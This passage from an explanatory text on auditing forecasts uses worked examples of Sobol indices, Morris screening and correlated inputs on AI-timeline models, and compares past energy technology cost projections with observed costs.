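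6. Divide the spread of the results among the parameters.

Software does the last three steps, but the modeller has to do the first three, and for a new technology that mostly means guessing about parameters that are themselves guesses.

### Ranges and shapes

A range can come from past data, from the spread of published estimates, or from experts using a procedure like SHELF or IDEA. For the small AI model, suppose that the number of factors of ten still needed is normally distributed with a mean of 12 and a standard deviation of 2, and that the years per factor are normally distributed with a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.45. The 90% range of a normal distribution extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the mean, which gives 8.7 to 15.3 factors and 1.06 to 2.54 years per factor.

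The shape of the curve matters more when the range is wide. Suppose an expert gives a 90% range of 1 to 10 years for some step but doesn't say which curve to use. A normal curve fitted to that range has a median of 5.5 years and gives a 2% chance that the step takes a negative amount of time. A lognormal curve, on which the logarithm of the quantity follows a normal curve, never goes below zero and has a median of 3.2 years.

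Monte Carlo sampling, the simplest method, draws the combinations at random. Latin hypercube sampling spreads them more evenly by cutting each parameter's range into equally likely slices and drawing once from each.

### Dividing the spread in the AI model

Analysts usually measure the spread as variance, the square of the standard deviation. The AI model needs no computer for this, because the variance of a product of two independent quantities splits exactly into three parts:

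variance of the wait = (mean years × SD of factors)² + (mean factors × SD of years)² + (SD of factors × SD of years)²

SD is the standard deviation. The last part is the interaction, which appears only when both quantities differ from their means. The table gives the parts for the range above and for one twice as wide.

| Source of the variance | SD of factors needed is 2 | SD of factors needed is 4 |
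| --- | --- | --- |
| Factors of ten needed | (1.8 × 2)² = 12.96, or 30% | (1.8 × 4)² = 51.84, or 62% |
| Years per factor | (12 × 0.45)² = 29.16, or 68% | 29.16, or 35% |
| Interaction | (2 × 0.45)² = 0.81, or 2% | (4 × 0.45)² = 3.24, or 4% |
| Total | 42.93 | 84.24 |

With the narrower range, the pace of progress causes most of the uncertainty, and a funder would pay for better data on training runs. Widening the range reflects only a change in one person's opinion about how unsure to be, but it makes the distance to the target the main source of uncertainty, so the funder would instead want research on what the target system requires.

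Pace and the factors needed matter equally when the standard deviation of the factors needed is 3, because each parameter's standard deviation is then a quarter of its mean. An auditor should report that threshold along with the ranking. Readers can then dispute a specific claim, such as "Pace matters most unless the 90% range for the factors needed is wider than about 7 to 17."

### Testing the ranking without new runs

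In a model with many parameters, nobody can find the tipping points by hand, and repeating the analysis for every alternative range may take too long. But the auditor can reuse the old runs, weighting each one by how likely its inputs are under the new curves divided by how likely they were under the old ones, and then recalculate the shares from the weighted results.

Hart and Gremaud automate this in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018). Their method searches for the change in the input curves that would move a parameter's share the most, within a limit on how far the curves may shift, and then recalculates the shares by reweighting the existing runs. The user doesn't have to supply alternative ranges or run the model again.

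Reweighting works badly for widening a range. If the factors needed are sampled with a standard deviation of 2, only about one run in 750 has a value above 18. With a standard deviation of 4, about one in 15 should, so a handful of runs would have to represent a large part of the new curve. Sampling from the widest range that anyone defends and then reweighting towards the narrower ones works better.

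### Sobol indices

The percentages in the AI table are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', who set out the general theory in 1993. A parameter's first-order index is the share of the variance that it causes on its own:

first-order index = variance of (average result at each fixed value of the parameter) ÷ variance of the result

To picture this, fix the years per factor at 1.5, let everything else vary, and record the average wait. Do the same at 1.6, 1.7 and so on. If these averages differ a lot, the parameter matters. The total index adds every interaction that the parameter takes part in:

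total index = 1 − (first-order index of all the other parameters taken as a group)

In the AI model with the narrower range, the first-order indices are 30% and 68%, and the total indices are 32% and 70%. The totals add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction.

An auditor needs both the first-order and the total index. The first-order index is the share of the output's variance that would disappear, on average, if someone found out the parameter's true value, so it helps the auditor decide which parameters to measure. A total index near zero means that fixing the parameter at its central value would have little effect on the spread of the output. A low first-order index doesn't justify fixing the parameter, because it may act mainly through interactions with other parameters.

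The gap between the first-order and total indices can be large. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (Iooss and Lemaître, 2014) uses a small model of a river, a dyke and the cost of flooding. The river's peak flow causes 36% of the variance in cost on its own and 48% with its interactions. The five first-order indices add up to 86%, so interactions account for the remaining 14%.

For most models, the software estimates the indices from random runs:

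1. Draw two separate tables of random inputs, A and B, with n rows each and a column for every parameter.
2. For each parameter, make a copy of A in which that parameter's column comes from B.
3. Run the model on every row of every table.
4. To get a parameter's total index, compare each result from A with the result from the matching row of the copy. Square the differences, average them, halve the average and divide by the variance.

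Suppose a row of A has 10 factors needed and 2 years per factor, for a wait of 20 years, and the same row of B has 13 factors. The copy combines 13 factors with 2 years per factor, for a wait of 26 years. The difference is 6, and its square is 36. Over thousands of rows, the squared differences average about 27.5, and half of that divided by 42.93 is 0.32, the total index for the factors needed.

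With p parameters there are p + 2 tables, so the method takes n × (p + 2) runs, and n has to be large. Iooss and Lemaître say that estimating one parameter's index to within 10% can take 10,000 runs.

### Morris screening

Max Morris's method, from 1991, takes far fewer runs. It varies one parameter at a time, but from many random starting points instead of a single central one. At each point, the software moves parameter j by a step Δ and records the elementary effect:

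elementary effect = (result after the step − result before it) ÷ Δ

Parameter ranges are usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1 so that the effects are comparable. After changing every parameter once, the software begins another path from a new starting point. For each parameter, the auditor then looks at μ*, the average size of its effects, and σ, their standard deviation. A large μ* means that the parameter is influential. A large σ means that its effect depends on the starting point, because the response is curved or the parameter interacts with others.

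Take the AI model with ranges of two standard deviations either side of the mean, so 8 to 16 factors and 0.9 to 2.7 years. Four paths of three runs each might give these effects, in years of waiting:

| Parameter | Path 1 | Path 2 | Path 3 | Path 4 | μ* | σ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factors needed | 7.2 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 21.6 | 14.4 | 5.4 |
| Years per factor | 14.4 | 19.2 | 24.0 | 28.8 | 21.6 | 5.4 |

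The number of factors needed has three times as large an effect in path 4 as in path 1, because path 4 changes it when each factor takes 2.7 years instead of 0.9. After 12 runs, the ranking agrees with the Sobol indices. But it is just as fragile, because doubling the width of the range for the number of factors needed doubles its μ* to 28.8 and reverses the order.

An auditor can use Morris's method to find out which parameters can be ignored. The method doesn't divide the variance among the parameters, so it can't show that one of them causes 68% of the uncertainty. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes a version that adds starting points for the parameters that look unimportant, since discarding one by mistake is the error that matters most.

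### Choosing a method by the number of runs

The table assumes 10 paths for Morris's method, n = 1,000 for the Sobol indices, and 33 parameters, the number in the AI Futures Model.

| Method | Runs for p parameters | 6 parameters | 33 parameters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time | 2p + 1 | 13 | 67 |
| Morris | 10 × (p + 1) | 70 | 340 |
| Sobol | 1,000 × (p + 2) | 8,000 | 35,000 |

The three small models run fast enough that there is no reason to use a less thorough method than Sobol indices. With a model that takes an hour per run, 35,000 runs would take four years on one machine. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) estimates that Sobol indices for 12 inputs require 14,000 runs or more, about a hundred times as many as Morris's method. A 2018 study of blood flow in the lungs, *Sensitivity analysis and uncertainty quantification of 1D models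 of the pulmonary circulation*, used Morris's method because it requires fewer runs, and cited evidence that its results agree well with total Sobol indices.

Many auditors use Morris to drop the unimportant parameters, then run Sobol on the rest. In the flood model, 45 runs were enough to show that three of the eight inputs had no influence.

The alternative is an emulator, a fast statistical approximation like the one that Burton and colleagues trained on 500 runs of their electricity model. Iooss and Lemaître trained one on 100 runs of the flood model and calculated the indices from it. The largest error, measured against indices from 70 million runs of the model itself, was about a sixth. An emulator can miss a sharp jump that none of its training runs came near, so the auditor should check its predictions on runs it wasn't trained on. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity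 Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) used 1,000 runs for an emulator of a material-strength model. It recommends Sobol indices only to modellers who can do enough runs to make the emulator accurate.

### Parameters that move together

All the calculations so far treat the parameters as independent. Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues write in *The Future of Sensitivity Analysis* that nearly all applications make this assumption, and that ignoring correlation can heavily bias the results or even make them false. Parameters are correlated when high values of one tend to come with high values of another, either in the world or in the guesser's beliefs. This is easy to confuse with interaction, which is a property of the model's equations.

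In the AI model, a forecaster who underestimates how hard the problem is will probably guess too few factors of ten and too short a time for each. If the correlation between the two guesses is 0.5, the standard deviation of the wait rises from 6.6 years to 7.9. The correlation can also be negative, when an analyst fits both numbers to the same data and a high value of one has to make up for a low value of the other. At −0.5, the standard deviation falls to 4.9 years. Neither change would show up in an analysis that assumed independence, and the mean wait moves by less than half a year in both cases.

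When the inputs are correlated, the indices also no longer divide the variance into separate shares. At a correlation of 0.5, the first-order indices become 64% for the factors needed and 83% for the years per factor. They add up to well over 100% because learning one quantity also tells you something about the other. The total indices fall to 17% and 36%, below the first-order ones. This can't happen with independent inputs, so an auditor who sees it can't read the indices as shares of the variance.

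Usually nobody has data on the correlation between two guessed parameters, so the modeller has to estimate it by judgement too. For the few pairs that are plausibly correlated, the modeller can at least run the analysis with correlations of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and report whether the ranking and the spread change.

### What lognormal shapes do

For the AI model, changing the shape of the curves doesn't change the shares if the parameters are independent and their means and standard deviations stay the same, because the variance formula uses nothing else. But the shape does change the extremes. The chance that the wait is under ten years is about 2.5% with normal curves and about 0.7% with lognormal curves that have the same means and standard deviations. That difference would matter to someone planning for early arrival, and the Sobol indices would not show it.

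Very wide lognormal ranges distort the shares of variance. Suppose a model multiplies two parameters, each with a 90% range from a tenth of its median to ten times its median, which isn't unusual for guesses about computation. The shares come out as 12% for each parameter and 75% for their interaction. A few enormous results, where both parameters happened to be high, supply most of the variance, so the model looks more complicated than it is. If the auditor analyses the logarithm of the result instead, the multiplication turns into addition, and each parameter's share is 50%, with no interaction.

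Variance can also be the wrong measure when results fall into two clusters, because the average then describes neither cluster. One of the energy studies below has this problem with nuclear power.

### What dominated in recent energy models

Barnes, Tehranchi and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA*, analysed 342 uncertain inputs to a model of the American energy system in 2030, state by state. Computing Sobol indices for all of them with n = 1,000 would take 344,000 runs. They ranked the inputs by elementary effects, kept the five most influential for each of five results, and ran a Monte Carlo analysis on those.

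Fuel prices dominated the cost of energy. The price a state gets for exporting natural gas was among the top three influences in 43 of the 48 states, and the price of imported gas was in 32. In California, Maine, Massachusetts and New York, the largest influence was the state's requirement for renewable electricity. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that this effect is strong partly because they varied the requirement from nothing to the full 2030 target. States with more ambitious targets therefore had wider ranges, which allowed the requirement to have a larger effect on cost.

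For total emissions, the most influential input in 38 states was the global warming potential of methane, which converts a tonne of methane into an equivalent amount of carbon dioxide. It is about 80 when warming is counted over 20 years and about 30 over a century. The choice of period is a decision about what to count, which no measurement will settle. Methane leak rates came next, and those can be measured. An auditor would do better to run the analysis separately for each period, so that this choice doesn't obscure the influence of inputs that research could measure more precisely.

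Müller, Schöb and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Identification of Technology Tipping Points in Deeply Decarbonised Energy Systems*, reached a different answer with 10,000 runs each for Germany and Britain. Their model finds the cheapest route to net-zero emissions, in 2045 for Germany and 2050 for Britain. The technologies' investment costs were the dominant inputs. The correlation between a technology's cost and the electricity it generates typically ran from −0.30 to −0.73. The square of a correlation is the share of the variance that a straight line explains, so even these inputs typically account for 9% to 53% of the variance in generation.

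Britain's nuclear results split into two clusters. In one, the country builds reactors that generate up to about 400 terawatt-hours a year, and in the other it builds few or none. Hardly any run produced the average of the two, so Müller and colleagues looked for the cost below which the model starts to build nuclear. In 2035 it was about €4,700 per kilowatt. For small modular reactors in 2030 it was €5,010, but a few runs included them at €6,600 and a few left them out at €2,600, depending on which other technologies were cheap.

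The two studies' results differ mainly because they address different questions. Little new infrastructure can be finished by 2030, so fuel prices can affect the American model's results much more than construction costs can. By 2045 almost all infrastructure can be replaced, so construction costs can matter more. The European model also has to meet its emissions target in every run, so uncertainty that might have affected emissions affects the choice of technology instead. The studies also use different parameter ranges and different measures of influence, one an elementary effect and the other a correlation. Comparing two rankings makes sense only after checking for all of these differences.

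Duan and Caldeira (2023) show how strongly the costs interact. In *Implications of uncertainty in technology cost projections for least-cost decarbonized electricity systems*, they modeled all 729 combinations of low, middle and high cost projections for six technologies. If only geothermal power reached its low cost, it dominated a carbon-free American electricity system. If wind also reached its low cost, geothermal lost much of its share, and if all six technologies did, geothermal couldn't compete. Duan and Caldeira concluded that nobody can confidently predict which technologies will dominate. They acknowledge that they treated the three projections as equally probable because they had no better basis for weighting them.

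### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project wrote in December 2025 that only some of its model's parameter values rest on data and that "the rest are intuitive guesses". The group handles this with Monte Carlo simulations and, unlike most modellers, specified correlations between some of the parameters. In simulations where AI improves quickly at coding, it also tends to improve quickly at research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run.

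This choice affects the forecast of what happens after AI automates coding. In 17% of all simulations, each doubling of AI's speed-up of research would take at most about 70% as long as the one before if better research taste were the only thing driving it. That share rises to 35% among simulations that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Part of this link between an early milestone and faster progress afterwards comes from parameters that act both before and after the milestone, and part comes from the specified correlation. Kokotajlo isn't sure that the link is right. He suspects that progress could be extremely fast after a late milestone, because so much computing power will have accumulated by then, which would reverse the correlation.

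The date for Automated Coder depends most on how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, the present doubling time, and the horizon that the milestone requires. These parameters interact. Assuming that each doubling takes as long as the last puts Kokotajlo's date at 2034, but combining that assumption with the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, puts it at 2030.

In the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), a reader noticed that making the doublings less easy also lengthened the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence, from 2.7 years to more than four, although the horizon was supposed to matter only before the milestone. One of the developers suspected that this happened just because the parameter delayed the milestone to a period when computing power grows more slowly. To check, the developer delayed the milestone to about the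 same date by changing the present doubling time instead. The time from the milestone to superintelligence was four years and two months in both versions. The developer later added that the parameter may also change how steeply automation rises, so the check isn't conclusive.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) cut the larger model's 33 parameters to eight. Its author, Thomas Kwa, objected that changing only the larger model's parameter for how much easier doublings get could move the predicted date of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. His version leaves out the time horizon.

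Kwa's sensitivity analysis plots the median date for 99% automation of AI research against each parameter in turn, while drawing all the others at random from their ranges. This is similar to a first-order Sobol index, and much better than holding the others at their central values. The two parameters that stood out were how quickly software improvements get harder to find and how much more efficient AI has to become to raise the share of automated research tasks from 50% to 73%, for which Kwa's range is about 4.5-fold to 67-fold. The median date mostly stayed before 2036 unless both were high.

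Kwa calls his parameter values "basically educated guesses" and gives them independent triangular distributions. He also says that the larger model's conclusions are fairly robust to simplification. This is somewhat reassuring, but he took his structure from that model and some of his guesses from other forecasters, so the agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate forecasts would be. Removing the time horizon moved the uncertainty about it into the 4.5-to-67 range without reducing it. That range is easier to discuss but is also a guess.

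### Extreme values among many parameters

Adding parameters creates another difficulty, which has nothing to do with computing time. Elder, Moreno-Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Energy systems models are diagnostic tools, not projection machines*, ask how likely it is that at least one of many uncertain quantities turns out to be extreme. On a normal curve, a value falls more than three standard deviations from the mean about 0.27% of the time. With 250 independent quantities, the chance that none of them does is 0.9973^250, or about 51%, so the chance of at least one such surprise is about even. For two standard deviations, 15 quantities are enough. (A caption in the paper gives the three-deviation probability as 0.003%, which must be a slip, since the chance with 250 quantities would then be under 1%.)

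The central scenario also becomes less typical as parameters are added. If each parameter is equally likely to be low, middle or high, only one of the 729 combinations of six parameters has them all in the middle. With 20 parameters, it is one in about 3.5 billion. A modeller may be right that no other single combination is more likely than the central one, but almost every possible future differs from it.

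Elder and colleagues, who think energy models should explain mechanisms instead of making projections, add that leaving a quantity out of the model doesn't remove the uncertainty. The number of independent uncertainties in the energy system itself is what matters.

One surprise among 250 parameters may not matter. If a result is the sum of 250 equally important independent terms, a surprise of three standard deviations in one term moves the result by only about a fifth of the result's standard deviation. Elder and colleagues acknowledge that many real uncertainties are bounded or correlated, and that a model may not respond to some of them. The argument is much stronger for models with thresholds, like the British nuclear one, where a single cheap technology can displace another entirely.

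The calculation also assumes that the modeller's standard deviations are right, but any that come from overconfident experts will be too small. If the true standard deviations are one and a half times the stated ones, a value three stated deviations out is only two true deviations out, and the number of parameters needed for an even chance of a surprise drops from 250 to 15.

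## Comparing energy cost guesses with what happened

An auditor can't tell from a model alone whether its stated ranges are wide enough, and has to compare old guesses with what happened. Energy is a good field for this because analysts have published cost forecasts for decades, and many of the target years have passed.

### Scoring an old guess

Scoring takes five steps:

1. Fix the date of the guess, and find out which data the forecaster had by then.
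2. Find an observed cost that covers the same things.
3. Convert both numbers to one currency at one year's prices.
4. Divide the guess by the observed cost. A ratio above 1 means that the guess was too high.
5. If the guess came with a range, record whether it contains the observed cost, and work out the coverage over many such guesses.

Whether a forecast looks too high or too low can depend on which kind of installation it is compared with. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* used prices from 1977 to 2009 to forecast that household-scale solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an error band of 3 to 12 cents. In *Are we too pessimistic?* (2025), a review of 40 studies, Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues put the cost at large solar plants in 2022 at about 5 cents, which would make the forecast only 20% too high. But the forecast was for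 rooftops, where costs in 2024 ranged at least from 8 to 19 cents, so it was between a quarter and two thirds too low. Adjusting for inflation would shrink this gap somewhat, because the newer costs are in newer dollars. The error band can't be used to check coverage, because it shows the expected size of the error and isn't a 90% range.

The third step is easy to get wrong too. Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues write in one place that their costs are in 2023 dollars and in another that they are in 2021 dollars. US consumer prices rose by about 12% between those years, so a reader can't conclude much from a 10% difference between a projection and an observed cost.

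Definitions also change within a single series. The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL) used to give the cost of a solar plant per kilowatt of panel capacity, and now gives it per kilowatt that the plant can send to the grid. In *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), a dataset drawn from 114 studies, the same team multiplies NREL's older figures by 1.34 to make them comparable with the newer ones.

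### Six technologies, with 2019 as the test

The broadest comparison of methods is by Meng and colleagues, who found, as noted earlier, that statistical models beat experts. They generated forecasts as of various past years, using one method at a time, and compared them with the costs observed in 2019. CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* lists the six technologies: nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, and alkaline and PEM electrolysers.

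The expert forecasts came from elicitations, of which the researchers' database has 25 sets from 2007 to 2016. The researchers compared these forecasts with four model-based methods of two kinds. Methods based on Wright's law use the learning-rate formula. Methods based on Moore's law assume that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, regardless of production.

The 90% ranges from all four model-based methods contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, though to varying degrees. The models' medians were also closer to the observed cost for five of the six technologies. In a separate comparison of forecasts for 2030, Meng and colleagues found that experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models did, which fits the overconfidence that calibration tests find.

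Expert forecasts and extrapolations of past trends were both too pessimistic. For five of the six technologies, their median predictions for 2019 were above the observed costs. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause is structural change in the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and social and market forces. Extrapolation can't anticipate such a change, and the experts mostly didn't anticipate it either.

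The coverage result is better evidence of a general pattern than the direction of the misses. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, at least five of six would miss on the same side about 22% of the time by chance. The six technologies also aren't independent tests, since the same policies and cheap borrowing affected several of them. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports the researchers' own caveats that the horizons were ten years at most, the technologies were few, and some elicited ranges did contain the true cost. The statistical methods also need a cost history, which the newest technologies lack.

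### What wind experts expected in 2015 and 2020

In 2015, Wiser, Jenni and colleagues asked 163 wind specialists how the levelized cost of wind power, a project's lifetime cost divided by the electricity it generates, would change (*Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, 2016). The median forecasts were a fall of 24% to 30% by 2030 and 35% to 41% by 2050, depending on the type of wind power.

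By 2019, five years after the survey's starting point, onshore costs had fallen by 28% to 36% and offshore costs by 28% to 49%, depending on the data source. Costs had therefore fallen about as much in five years as the typical expert expected in sixteen. Both were below even the median expert's low-cost case, and each was supposed to have a 10% chance of falling that low. Two such misses would be a one-in-a-hundred event if they were independent, but they were not, because cheap finance and cheap steel had lowered both costs.

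Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) reports that virtually all forecasts from around 2015 were wrong, not just the experts'. Onshore costs had long been falling by 10% to 20% per doubling of capacity, but fell by 35% to 46% per doubling from 2014 to 2019. An analyst who extrapolated the old learning rate would have been off by about as much as the survey was. Offshore costs had risen from 2000 to 2014, so extrapolation would have predicted further increases, while the experts correctly predicted a fall. For wind, the case for preferring statistical models is weaker than Meng and colleagues' overall result suggests.

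Several things went faster than the experts had assumed. Governments replaced fixed payments with auctions, which pushed bidders to cut costs, and turbines achieved almost half of the growth forecast for 2030 in the first five years. The survey had told respondents to ignore interest rates and material prices, so they weren't responsible for the error those factors caused, but adjusting for them closes only a small part of the gap between forecast and actual costs onshore. Respondents whose low and median estimates were further apart were more accurate, while the kind of organisation they worked for made no difference.

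Wiser, Rand and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and Offshore Wind Energy*, repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts. They required each expert to supply their own starting cost, because the default figure on the 2015 form could have acted as an anchor. Expected costs for 2050 were about half those in the first survey, and the ranges covering the middle 50% of answers in each survey hardly overlapped.

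Most of that apparent change of mind came from the new starting point. The experts expected about the same further percentage fall in costs as they had in 2015, and their answers imply learning rates of roughly 13% onshore and 14% offshore. They seem to have treated the previous five years as a one-off jump. That was a defensible reading of the long-run record, but they would have answered the same way if they had learned nothing about the pace of change.

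### Wind and solar since 2021

The jump partly reversed offshore within three years of the second survey. In British auctions, new offshore wind farms won contracts at about £37 per megawatt-hour in 2022. In 2023, nobody bid at the government's maximum of £44. In 2024, after the government raised the maximum, new projects won at about £59, nearly 60% above the 2022 price (all prices in 2012 money). Clean Air Task Force (2023) points to failed procurements and cancellations in Britain and the United States, and to moderate cost increases in solar and onshore wind. It blames the offshore failures on rigid adherence to particular forecasts and recommends that planners also test limited cost declines and moderate increases.

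These prices are not a fair test of the 2020 survey. An auction price includes the developer's profit and, in Britain, the cost of the link to shore, which the survey excluded. The experts were again told to ignore material prices and interest rates, which were among the main things that changed. Their first forecast year was 2025, and their high-cost case allowed for near-term increases. But the episode does show that an answer that leaves out the cost of capital is of little use to a modeller. Anyone who uses the survey's figures in a model has to add a separate guess for interest rates, and for offshore wind that guess might matter more than the experts' opinion about turbines.

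The choice of test year also affects how accurate a forecast looks. Meng and colleagues tested against 2019, near the end of a long period of falling costs and low interest rates. An offshore wind forecast that was too high for 2019 could look about right for 2023. For solar, a later test would probably make the forecasts look worse. Module prices rose slightly in 2021 and 2022 but almost halved during 2023, and by 2024 large plants cost less than $500 per kilowatt to build.

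### Minimum costs and growth limits in large models

Many forecasts of solar costs come from integrated assessment models, which represent the economy, the energy system and the climate together and inform the UN's climate panel. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams of how fast the cost of building solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year and were all below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year.

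With compounding, a system that cost $100 in 2010 would have cost $77 in 2020 at the average projected rate of decline, and at least $54 at the fastest. It actually cost about $20, so the average projection was nearly four times the actual cost. The modelling teams started from 2010 costs but reported these projections in 2014, when costs had already been falling for several years, so treating the projections as 2010 forecasts makes them look better than they were.

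The models mostly use learning rates, as the small energy model does, yet their solar costs fell too slowly. Way and colleagues attribute much of this to two other guesses, the minimum cost and the growth limit. Actual solar costs have repeatedly fallen below the minimums that modellers had set. The growth limit had the weakest support of any guess in the small model's inventory, and solar output grew by an average of 44% a year over 30 years. Both limits push the models towards more expensive solar and less of it.

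Modellers set the limits because many of these models choose the cheapest path with perfect knowledge of the future, and would otherwise build a technology implausibly fast in order to make it cheap. Way and colleagues avoid this problem by fixing production in advance, and they impose no minimum cost. They also use the past volatility of each technology's costs to estimate a range of future costs. For solar electricity in 2050 with fast growth, the 95% range is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. In tests on 50 technologies, with about 6,000 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, the errors were about as large as the method predicts.

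Those results are strong, but the tests leave out the guess about future production that a real forecaster has to make. The method estimates costs from production, and Way and colleagues gave it the actual production figures for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers. The tests therefore assess only the learning rate and its range.

Battery price forecasts still require someone to guess a limit on growth. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a collection of 1,100 expert forecasts in which battery packs reach about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Actual prices reached that level in 2024. The paper recommends learning curves instead and arrives at $27 for 2050, with costs falling 28% per doubling and production growing 60% a year. But 60% growth for 26 years would be more than 17 doublings, which would bring the price down to about 30 cents. A price of $27 takes only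 four doublings, or about six years of such growth. The forecast must therefore assume that growth slows sharply, and choosing when it slows amounts to setting a growth limit.

Zielonka and Trutnevyte (2025), in *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, tested projections of technology growth. They fitted up to 72 growth curve variants to each technology in each country, weighted them by past performance and checked the resulting projections against data from 2017 to 2022. Solar, heat pumps and electric and hybrid cars tended to grow faster than the median projection, biogas grew more slowly, and wind was close to it. Most outcomes fell within the middle half of the projected range, so the ranges were, if anything, slightly too wide, which is unusual.

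### What successive editions give away

An auditor doesn't always have to wait for the target year. NREL publishes new cost projections every year, and Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues compare what its 2015 and 2024 editions gave for the cost of building an American plant in 2050, in 2024 dollars per kilowatt:

| Technology | 2015 edition | 2024 edition | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large solar plant | $1,500 | $700 | −53% |
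| Onshore wind | $2,200 | $1,200 | −45% |
| Offshore wind | $5,900 | $3,300 | −44% |

A forecaster who uses the available evidence well shouldn't keep revising estimates in the same direction. Three large cuts in nine years suggest that the early editions were too cautious. They don't prove it, because the 2024 edition could also be wrong, and its offshore figure now looks optimistic beside recent auctions.

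Newer projections have improved but still tend to flatten out after 2030. In the 2025 review, most projections for grid batteries in 2030 were between $125 and $180 per kilowatt-hour, while the observed cost was already around $100. Projections for offshore wind were close to observed costs. For rooftop solar, even the highest projection was below the average observed cost of electricity.

### Guesses that were too hopeful

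Rooftop solar is a mild case. For carbon capture, nuclear construction and green hydrogen, hopeful guesses have missed by much more.

Companies have captured carbon dioxide commercially for about 50 years to push more oil out of old wells, and according to Way and colleagues the cost hasn't fallen at all in that time. A modeller who had assumed even a 10% learning rate would have forecast a 41% fall over five doublings of cumulative production. Individual projects have also cost more than expected. The Kemper plant in Mississippi, which its owner designed to turn coal into gas and capture the carbon dioxide, went from an estimate of under $3 billion to about $7.5 billion. In 2017 the owner abandoned both coal gasification and carbon capture there.

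The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia expected its two new nuclear reactors to cost about $14 billion. The reactors started up about seven years late and cost more than $30 billion, so the ratio of guessed to actual cost was below 0.5.

*Water electrolysis* describes an elicitation in which 22 people from industry and academia estimated the cost of electrolysers, which make green hydrogen with renewable electricity. They put a PEM system at $1,900 per kilowatt in 2015 and $900 in 2030, with a range of $300 to $1,500. They expected the cost of alkaline systems to fall from $1,100 to $700. A straight line between the two PEM figures gives $1,300 in 2024. The IEA has estimated about $2,000 per kilowatt or more for complete installed plants outside China.

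Some of that gap probably arises because an installed plant includes engineering and building work that the experts may not have counted. But a Western-made PEM stack alone costs about $600, the figure that Atouife and Jenkins used, so everything else would have to cost only $300 for the 2030 estimate to be right. Chinese plants are much cheaper, and Vatankhah Ghadim and colleagues describe published projections for green hydrogen as too pessimistic, like those for solar. Projections can be too optimistic for some machines and countries and too pessimistic for others. The 2030 estimate will be easy to check in a few years, once it is settled which machine the 22 experts had in mind.

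### What separates the two groups

Factories make millions of identical solar panels and battery cells, and can change the design every few months. A nuclear plant or a carbon capture unit is a large construction project that engineers adapt to one site, so they learn less from each one, and each comes years after the last. This difference in modularity also appears in Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, where the statistical methods gave lower costs than the experts for the more modular technologies and higher costs for the less modular ones.

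Rooftop and large-scale solar are useful to compare because they use much the same panels. On an American roof, labour, sales and other site costs make up a large part of the bill, and the panel's learning rate doesn't apply to them. Factories also build offshore wind turbines, but each project needs its own foundations, ships and ports, and a shortage of any of them raises the price. Sievert and colleagues use this pattern to forecast costs by rating a technology's components.

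Policy is a rival explanation for part of the pattern. Governments subsidised solar and wind for decades, created a reliable market and then introduced auctions. Carbon capture never had a market on that scale. A modeller can't assume that modular design will make a new machine cheap if nobody will buy the first thousand. Policy probably isn't the whole explanation, since governments have supported nuclear power heavily and its costs still rose in several countries.

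The sample of technologies distorts the comparison in both directions. Way and colleagues write that costs stay roughly constant for the vast majority of technologies, and they chose solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers partly because their progress was strong and well documented. The 2025 dataset leaves out nuclear, geothermal and bioenergy, partly because their costs depend so much on the site, and drops figures far from the average that the team couldn't explain. The sample therefore can't show that forecasters are always too pessimistic, because it consists mainly of technologies where that was likely.

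Vogtle and Kemper are no more representative. People remember them because they went badly, while reactor programmes with positive learning rates get less attention. Abandoned projects never have a final cost, so the most optimistic guesses may be missing from the record whatever the choice of examples.

An auditor can avoid picking guesses to fit a conclusion by choosing them before looking at the outcomes. The auditor could take every cost projection in one report, or every technology that a ministry listed in a given year, and score them all, counting the abandoned ones as too hopeful. New guesses could then be compared with the ratio between actual and projected cost for each group. Cutting every forecast by 30% because of the solar record would make the forecast for a first-of-its-kind carbon capture plant worse.

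### The reply that scenarios are not forecasts

Modellers often object to this kind of scoring. *Policy Insights from the EMF 32 Study on U.S. Carbon Tax Scenarios* explains, under the heading "Scenarios, not forecasts", that the modellers wanted to compare plausible futures under different policies. It quotes the US Energy Information Administration, which says that projections are "not predictions of what will happen" but show what may happen under given assumptions.

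Modellers can fairly defend a scenario's output by pointing out that it depends on the policies assumed. If a scenario assumes no new climate policy and governments then introduce some, its forecast of coal use will be wrong without any mistake by the modeller. This defence is much weaker for inputs. A minimum cost for solar panels is a claim about what panels can cost, and whether it's true doesn't depend on policy. The comparison by Way and colleagues also partly allows for the objection, because the cost curves they plot against history come from the scenarios with the strongest climate policies and the fastest technological progress, and those were too high as well.

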